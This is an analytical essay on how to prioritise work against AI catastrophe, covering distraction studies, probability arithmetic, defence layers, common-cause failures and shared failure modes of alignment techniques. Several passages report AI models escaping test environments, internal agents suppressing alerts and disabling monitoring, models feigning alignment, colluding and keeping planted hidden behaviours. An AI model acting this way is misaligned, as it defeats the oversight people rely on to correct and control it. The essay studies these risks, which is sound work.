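Attention came much faster than binding rules. The senators' talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In early December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). But the accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control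 Deadlines* (2026). Three federal bills would let the government block dangerous models, but all three were still proposals on 4 December, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them.

Suppose a donor had planned in June 2026 to pay for better isolation of AI agents during OpenAI's tests. After July, OpenAI had strong legal and commercial reasons to pay for that itself, so the donor's money would probably have made little difference. A donor who had planned to train independent auditors would have been in a much better position, because six companies suddenly needed auditors and two of the three bills rely on independent organizations to evaluate models. Attention from others can therefore replace a piece of work or make it more useful, and a single figure for a whole threat, such as two-thirds, doesn't distinguish between these effects.

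### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Extra effort on A can also divert work from the remainder. If it diverted half a unit for every unit of work on A, it would remove 0.10 from A but give up 0.075 on the remainder, for a net benefit of only 0.025.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that this kind of distraction is a real danger. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can't consider every risk, and money goes to whatever society calls a priority. Attention is also limited, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. Rules written for superintelligence may also fit other problems badly. For example, limits on the open release of AI models might help prevent an uncontrollable AI, but could hinder efforts to make AI more transparent or to stop monopolies. Richards and colleagues accept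 that some research on the risk of extinction is worthwhile, and object only to ranking that risk with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

A 2023 *Nature* editorial was blunter. Its headline, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticizes, was "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today."

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had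 ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style constant.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should give immediate harms lower ratings than the control group. The results were:

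| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of the existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

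The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment accounts for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is what the distraction claim predicts, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Study 3, which had more participants but none who were British, found no such drop. The headlines did raise people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants in Study 3 still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

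This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about present harms. It is much weaker evidence about budgets and laws, because a legislature can't pass every bill, while a person filling in these scales can give every danger a nine. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes cautiously concludes that talking about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

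Events in 2026 offer some evidence for each side. Congress had limited time, because most members were about to leave Washington until after the November election just as their interest in AI grew. But at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbot's alleged harms to children and adults when California sued over the break-in. State officials could evidently pursue both kinds of harm, although they might have brought more cases over the chatbot if the break-in had never happened.

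Talk of extinction may not attract much effort. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilization, and that concern rises more when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, A remains neglected, which makes extra work on it more valuable. Coxon's warning is a weak counterexample, since it reportedly led to negotiations over a Senate bill within days, but they stalled in less than three weeks.

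### Earlier threats and survivable threats

An earlier threat leaves less time to act, which is a reason to begin with it. Suppose one threat could arrive next year and another in ten years, and a team can work on only one at a time. The team can spend the first year on the earlier threat and still have nine years for the later one, but if it begins with the later one, its work on the earlier one may come too late. This favours starting with misuse or accidents if they are likely to arrive before a takeover.

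Work on a distant threat may still need to start early if it takes a long time. Legislation is one example. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing in September 2026 that laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. The bill that Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. If that happened in January 2027, the measures would start in July 2028, two months before the end of Hobbhahn's two-year period. If it happened six months later, they would start four months after the period ended.

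People can also learn from a threat they survive. Imagine a threat that would strike three times if nobody responded, with a loss of 10 units each time. If people learn enough from the first disaster to prevent the other two, advance work can save only the first 10 units, because later efforts would save the other 20 anyway. Extinction, with a loss of 100 units, leaves nobody to learn from it, so all the work to prevent it has to come beforehand. This is a reason to put more of the advance work into A, or at least into the part of A that nobody would survive.

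Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and said that "next time, we may not be so lucky." But warnings help only if people act on them, and OpenAI missed several before its models reached Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), there were signs that the models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. In October, months after the break-in, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Bonta's lawsuit. Later warnings may also be harder to understand. Hobbhahn said that researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in language that people couldn't fully understand, and that they have no reliable solution.

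Richards and colleagues are more hopeful about warnings. Before an AI system could do without people, they argue, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and each step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. They would know in advance that the danger was becoming real, so there would be little harm in waiting. An automated mine is certainly harder to overlook than an odd entry in a log file. But noticing a step is not the same as stopping it. Senator Joni Ernst opposed a pause at the hearing on the grounds that China wouldn't pause either, and governments could say the same at every checkpoint. (Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a country that restricts the internet so heavily would let AI agents run wild.)

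### Surviving two threats

Work that nobody else would have done can still achieve little if a different threat then kills the people it saved. Take two independent threats with probabilities a and b, either of which would wipe out humanity. This example is separate from the running one, where A and the remainder never happen together and their probabilities simply add up to 20%. Here, the same future can contain both threats, and humanity survives only if it escapes both:

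chance of survival = (1 − a)(1 − b)

| a | b | Chance of survival | Gain from removing the first threat | Gain from removing the second threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 76% | 4 points | 19 points |
| 90% | 20% | 8% | 72 points | 2 points |

In the upper row, the second threat would strike in 20 of 100 futures. The first threat would also strike in one of those, so removing the second saves 19 futures. In the lower row, the first threat would also strike in 18 of the 20, so removing the second saves only two.

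The philosopher Toby Ord discusses how to combine risks in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk. The total risk depends on how the risks are related, and when they are independent, the largest ones matter even more than their probabilities suggest. In the upper row, the second threat is four times as probable as the first, but removing it reduces the total risk by 4.75 times as much. For independent threats, the ratio of these reductions equals the ratio of the threats' odds, which here are 1 to 4 for the second and 1 to 19 for the first.

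So if two separate threats would both be fatal and a year of work removes the same share of either, the more probable one is always the better target. But this doesn't support preferring a scenario because it contains another, since these threats are separate. The result also depends on the threats being independent. In the upper row, if the first threat struck only in futures where the second did too, removing the first would gain nothing, while removing the second would gain 15 points.

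The lower row is roughly how a pessimist about AI takeover might see the situation, with misuse as the second threat. If AI is extremely hard to control, preventing misuse mostly saves people whom a takeover would kill anyway. Removing the second threat raises the chance of survival by a quarter in both rows, but that is a gain of 19 percentage points in the upper row (from 76% to 95%) and only 2 in the lower row (from 8% to 10%).

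The pessimist has less reason to ignore misuse if somebody else might prevent a takeover. In the lower row, removing the misuse threat gains 2 points if the takeover threat remains and 20 points if it is gone. Removing both gains 92 points, more than the 74 points from adding together the gains of removing each one alone. So a team deciding whether to work on misuse has to estimate how likely other people are to prevent a takeover, as well as how many are already working on misuse.

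## Defences that cover several threats or fail together

So far, each unit of effort in the running example has gone either to A, in which an AI system causes a catastrophe while pursuing its own goals, or to the remainder, which covers every other route. Many real measures can help against both. Better computer security at an AI company makes it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model, and may also make it harder for the model to copy itself to computers outside the company. People put effort into specific measures, such as security staff, tests, laws and food stores, so they need to compare measures rather than threats.

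### The benefit of a measure

To calculate a measure's benefit, an analyst divides the future into cases that don't overlap, works out

probability × severity × net share removed

for each case, and adds up the results. The net share is the share of a case's expected loss that the measure removes, minus whatever would have gone anyway. It makes no difference whether the measure makes the case less likely or less harmful, since a 10% cut in either removes 10% of the expected loss.

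In the running example, the net share that one unit of effort removes is 3.3% if it is aimed at the remainder and 2% if it is aimed at A. Suppose a third measure costs the same and works against both, though a little less well. (Its shares are invented, like the others.)

| Measure | Net share of the remainder removed | Net share of A removed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the remainder | 3.3% | 0% | 0.05 |
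| Aimed at A | 0% | 2% | 0.10 |
| Broad | 3% | 1.5% | 0.045 + 0.075 = 0.12 |

The broad measure achieves the most overall, even though it isn't the best one against either threat. A team that first picked a threat and then the best measure against it would therefore never choose the broad measure.

A broad measure is not always better, though. If it removed only 1% of A, its benefit would be 0.095, slightly less than that of the measure aimed at A.

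### When the monotonicity argument succeeds

There is one comparison in which the broader scenario really does deserve priority just because it is broader. Suppose one measure removes some share of everything in B, and another removes the same share of A alone at the same cost. Then

benefit of the broad measure = share × (loss from A + loss from the remainder)

benefit of the narrow measure = share × loss from A

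The difference is the share multiplied by the loss from the remainder, which can't be negative, so the broad measure does at least as much good as the narrow one. The proof is the same as the monotonicity rule's, with expected losses in place of probabilities. The analyst doesn't have to know how probable A is, or how much worse it is than the remainder.

The "same share" condition is hard to meet, because a measure designed for many routes to catastrophe will often be weaker against each of them than one designed for a single route. How much weakness is acceptable depends on how much of the expected loss comes from A. The table uses the three invented analysts from the discussion of disputed probabilities and assumes that a narrow measure removes 2% of A.

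| Analyst | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from all of B | Share of B that a broad measure must remove to match the narrow one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.34% |
| Moderate | 5 | 6.5 | 1.54% |
| Worried | 30 | 31 | 1.94% |

A broad measure can match the narrow one for the sceptical analyst even if it is only about a sixth as strong. For the worried analyst, nearly all of the loss comes from A, so the broad measure has to be almost as strong as the narrow one. The argument "work on B, since it includes A" is therefore right for some measures and wrong for others, and P(B) alone isn't enough to tell which.

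### Does a defence against the stronger adversary cover the weaker one?

A lock that stops a professional burglar will usually stop an amateur too. If defences against AI threats worked this way, a team could prepare for the most dangerous adversary, an AI system with hostile goals of its own, and be protected from human criminals without extra work.

The claim that a defence against a stronger threat also covers a weaker one comes closest to being true by definition in cryptography. In secure computation, several parties calculate a result from their private data without showing the data to one another. A "semi-honest" adversary follows the rules but tries to learn extra information from the messages it receives, while a "malicious" adversary can also break the rules. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois, semi-honest security means security against one known program,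 and malicious security means security against every program that runs in a reasonable time. A malicious adversary could choose to follow the rules, so a defence against malicious adversaries ought to cover semi-honest ones too.

*A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security* (Hazay and Lindell, 2010) describes an exception, in which a protocol is secure against malicious adversaries but not against semi-honest ones. Suppose Ann and Bob each state privately whether they would like to go on a date, and Bob is supposed to learn only whether both said yes. In a careless protocol, Ann sends Bob her answer. By the usual definition, this is secure against malicious adversaries, because a malicious Bob could always have said yes falsely and worked out her answer from the result. But a Bob who honestly says no shouldn't find out what Ann said, and he does. Hazay and Lindell repair the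 definition by letting the semi-honest adversary change its input as well.

In cryptography, a stronger adversary corresponds to a logically weaker scenario, because "the adversary might do anything" assumes less than "the adversary will follow the rules". A defence against the stronger adversary therefore also works against the weaker one, but it is harder to make efficient. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* explains that, many years after researchers had proved that protection against malicious adversaries was possible, very few truly efficient protocols provided it. The paper therefore proposes an intermediate adversary, which is willing to cheat but is more restricted than a malicious one. Solving the easier problem can also help solve the harder one. According to the Illinois notes, "compilers" can automatically turn a protocol that is secure against semi-honest adversaries into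 one that is secure against malicious ones.

Some people hope for a similar result in AI safety. They expect that a way to align AI agents that can plan for themselves will also protect against the misuse of simpler systems, because the harder problem includes the easier one. Those who think misuse is more urgent reply that it could come before alignment research is finished. They add that preventing misuse mostly means regulating people, by controlling who has access to AI and monitoring what they do with it, whereas alignment means designing the AI's objectives.

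The analogy with cryptography fails here because both kinds of adversary in cryptography occupy the same position and send messages through the same protocol. In misuse, the adversary is a person using the AI as a tool, so an AI that does exactly what its user wants provides no protection.

An alignment technique may even increase the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that better alignment tends to do this, and note that the developers of one technique acknowledged that it made harmful systems easier to train. In the benefit formula, such a technique has a negative net share for misuse. Suppose it removes 3% of A but makes the remainder 4% larger. On the moderate analyst's figures, the benefit is 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09, less than the narrow measure's 0.10. On the sceptical analyst's figures, the technique does more harm than good, because it removes 0.003 from A and adds about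 0.02 to the remainder.

This isn't inevitable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that developers could give AI goals that are limited in time and scope, or align it with everyone's interests rather than just its users'. They also recommend good governance and "AI control" methods, which aim to keep an AI system from doing damage even if it is misaligned. Some defences of this kind block an action regardless of who attempts it. For example, a laboratory supplier that refuses all orders for dangerous material would turn away both terrorists and AI systems.

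### Layers of defence

Measures that act late in a catastrophe often cover more threats than those that act early. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild. An asteroid strike and a nuclear war require very different prevention, but either could fill the sky with dust or smoke and ruin harvests for years. Stored food would help in both cases.

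Even resilience doesn't remove the same share of every threat. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class AI that deliberately kills everyone among the "agency risks", in which somebody or something is trying to reach every survivor. Such an adversary can anticipate people's survival plans and counter them. A shelter that would protect its occupants from a pandemic might not protect them from a hostile AI, so resilience probably removes a larger share of the remainder than of A.

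The broadest measures in their framework deal with risk factors, which weaken many defences but are unlikely to kill everyone themselves. Bad global governance is one example. Regional wars are another, because they make it harder for countries to cooperate against other threats.

To cause extinction, a threat has to get through all three layers, so its probability is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction. Suppose c is 40%, g is 50% and e is 5%, which makes p 1%. Halving any of the three halves p, but halving c means lowering it by 20 percentage points, while halving e means lowering it by only 2.5. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which probability people can halve most often, not which they can lower by the most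 points. If a large asteroid hit the Earth, g would be close to 100% and very hard to reduce, so money would do more good in prevention and resilience.

Because each layer has diminishing returns, a large enough budget should usually cover all three, while a small one may be best spent entirely on one layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider only layers against a given threat or group of threats, so their framework doesn't settle how to divide money between A and the remainder. They also leave out interactions between defences. In a pandemic, travel restrictions might slow the spread of the disease but also delay research on a treatment.

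*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes AI risk in a similar way. Humanity survives if any one of four things happens: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, governments ban the research, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable systems whose goals do.

They estimate the chance that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. If each layer fails half the time regardless of the others, all four fail in about 6% of futures. If the first fails half the time, but each later one has a 70% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the figure rises to 17%.

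### Defences that fail for the same reason

When several defences fail at once for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes safety guidance for nuclear power plants, defines it as multiple failures of components "from shared root causes".

Rausand and Lundteigen's teaching slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause of such failures from the coupling factor, which is what the components share that exposes them all to that cause. For example, two pressure sensors may both miss a dangerous rise in pressure because solid material has blocked the pipe they share. The blockage is the root cause, and the pipe is the coupling factor. Other coupling factors include the same design, software, location or maintenance staff. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against a simple case of this, storing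 the plan for a power outage on a computer.

The most widely used way to estimate the effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared cause disables every component at once. If two defences each fail with probability q, then

chance that both fail ≈ beta × q + ((1 − beta) × q)²

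Two independent defences that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1% of the time. If a tenth of their failures have a shared cause, the first term is 1% and the second is 0.81%, for a total of about 1.8%. Adding more defences gives these results:

| Number of defences | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared | All fail, if half of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
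| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 5.00% |

Adding defences cannot lower the chance of total failure below the chance that a shared cause defeats them all. If three defences share a tenth of their failures, adding a fourth lowers the chance of total failure only from 1.07% to 1.01%. Halving the shared fraction instead lowers it to about 0.59%.

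The 37-question checklist in an international standard for industrial safety equipment gives estimates of beta between 0.5% and 10%. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary and that many of the questions are ambiguous. Defences against AI catastrophe have no comparable checklist and no long record of failures, so a beta of 10% is only an illustration, and the real figure could be far higher.

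Engineers can reduce common-cause failures by removing root causes or weakening the coupling between components. Removing a root cause is useful even if the components fail independently, because it makes each of them more reliable. Coupling can be harder to weaken. Using different kinds of equipment helps, but it also complicates the system and can lead to maintenance mistakes.

A single cause can also disable different layers of defence. In 1977, two planes collided on a runway in Tenerife in the deadliest accident in aviation history. As Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain, a terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert there. The congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and taking off, which would normally have kept them apart. Pressure to win a race between AI companies could similarly lead them to shorten safety tests, cut back on monitoring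 and oppose regulation all at once.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write programs to the same specification without communicating. Engineers had hoped to run several such programs together, so that when one failed the others would outvote it. But the programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if they failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way. It also cites later work by Hatton, who found that using several versions could still make a system usefully more reliable.

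*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats the experiment with AI. In tests of 48 programs that coding agents had written in three languages using 23 models, many still failed together. The paper is about companies that use AI to write, review and test software. If the same or similar models do all three jobs, they may introduce a flaw, overlook it and then fail to test for it. The paper also cites evidence that the errors of different models become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves.

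This is a serious problem for plans in which AI systems supervise other AI systems. A second model from another company is probably a better check than a second copy of the same model, but the experiment suggests that it is still far from independent.

### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether the main techniques for aligning AI would fail under the same conditions. In their extreme example, ten techniques each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times. If the techniques always fail together, the chance of failure is 10%, the same as with one technique.

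Three of the seven techniques analysed fit easily into the way companies already train AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) gets the ratings from another model, which follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalization, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.

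The other four are further from current practice or work differently. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then uses the results to train a stronger system.

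Dung and Mai compare these techniques under seven conditions:

| Condition | Techniques that might fail |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the extra cost or the loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification, perhaps debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate, perhaps Scientist AI |
| AI starts pretending to be aligned early in its training | All except debate and Scientist AI |
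| AI systems collude with one another | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate, iterated amplification, perhaps Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes AI misbehave more widely | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| AI behaves well in training but not in new situations | All except Scientist AI |

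The three techniques that require the fewest resources share almost all of their failure modes. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is very risky, even when a company combines all three. They cite an experiment in which three standard kinds of safety training together failed to remove a hidden behaviour that researchers had planted in a model.

They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. Debate could expose an AI that was only pretending to be aligned, which representation engineering might miss, while representation engineering doesn't depend on honest debaters or a competent judge. But this pair could also fail together if good behaviour in training didn't carry over to new situations, and nobody has shown that debate works in practice on the most capable models.

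Dung and Mai describe their theoretical analysis as highly exploratory. Their table doesn't estimate how likely each condition is, so a technique with two weaknesses could be less reliable than one with five. Two techniques that are vulnerable to the same condition won't necessarily both fail when it occurs. All seven techniques are mainly ways to make the AI itself safe, so the table gives little guidance about misuse.

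Their advice on research priorities doesn't depend on these details. They say researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures have little to do with those of existing ones. Suppose the current defence fails in 10 of 100 futures. If a new technique fails in only 8 futures, but those are 8 of the same 10, the two together still fail in 8. If another technique fails in 30 futures, but independently of the current defence, those two together fail in only 3.

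### Choosing a set of measures

Ranking measures individually can waste money if the value of one depends on which others are in place. In *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, Cox (2009) compares two common principles, choosing the set of measures that reduces risk most effectively and ranking measures to fund them from the top until the money runs out. Cox explains that the two conflict when the risk reductions are uncertain and correlated, as they often are in practice. Scoring systems for terrorism, environmental hazards and software flaws generally ignore these correlations.

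Ranking measures by how much risk each removes on its own can select the wrong combination when they overlap. Suppose two measures block the same attacks, so each would remove the same 10 percentage points of risk, and a third would remove a different 6 points. If there is only enough money for two, ranking selects the two 10-point measures, which together remove 10 points. Either of them combined with the third would remove 16.

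A planner could avoid this mistake by ranking the measures again after each choice. Once one of the 10-point measures was in place, the other would be worth nothing and the third would be worth 6 points. But re-ranking fails for measures that only work together. A monitor that detects dangerous behaviour and a mechanism for shutting the system down may each be useless without the other. If the pair would remove 12 points and another measure would remove 5 on its own, a planner who picked the best single measure each time would start with the 5-point measure and never choose the pair.

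Correlation between measures can matter even when their benefits simply add together. Suppose two measures each have a 50% chance of removing 10 points. The average total is 10 points whether or not they are correlated. But if both depend on the same assumption, such as that people can understand an AI system's reasoning, there is a 50% chance that neither works. If they depend on unrelated assumptions, that chance is 25%. A government that badly wants to avoid both measures failing should prefer a pair that depends on unrelated assumptions.

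IDA, a research organization that advises the US Department of Defense, makes a similar point about military spending. Planners have to choose sets of activities, so even a complete ranking of individual activities may not be enough for a good decision. But the number of possible sets grows quickly. There are 15,504 ways to fund 5 of 20 measures, and nobody has good estimates of how measures against AI catastrophe interact. It may be more realistic to look for large overlaps and obvious shared weaknesses than for the best possible set.

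Some measures also work against each other. Cappelen and colleagues point out that people who expect a ban to save humanity should be ready to use AI accidents to win support for one, whereas people who rely on detecting and disabling dangerous systems should try very hard to prevent accidents. Preventing accidents could therefore remove the opportunity to build support for a ban.

Overlap can change the choice between A and the remainder as well. In the running example, the broad measure has a benefit of 0.12, the measure aimed at A has 0.10 and the measure aimed at the remainder has 0.05. A team with two units to spend would take the first two if it went by the ranking. But suppose everything the broad measure removes from A is something the measure aimed at A would have removed too, while the broad measure and the one aimed at the remainder don't overlap:

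| Pair of measures | Removed from the remainder | Removed from A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad and aimed at A | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.145 |
| Aimed at A and aimed at the remainder | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Broad and aimed at the remainder | 0.095 | 0.075 | 0.17 |

The second unit is best spent on the measure that ranks last on its own. If the team had only one unit and another funder had already paid for the measure aimed at the remainder, the broad measure would still be the best choice, adding 0.12 compared with 0.10. If the funder had instead paid for the measure aimed at A, the broad measure would add only 0.045, and the team should work on the remainder.
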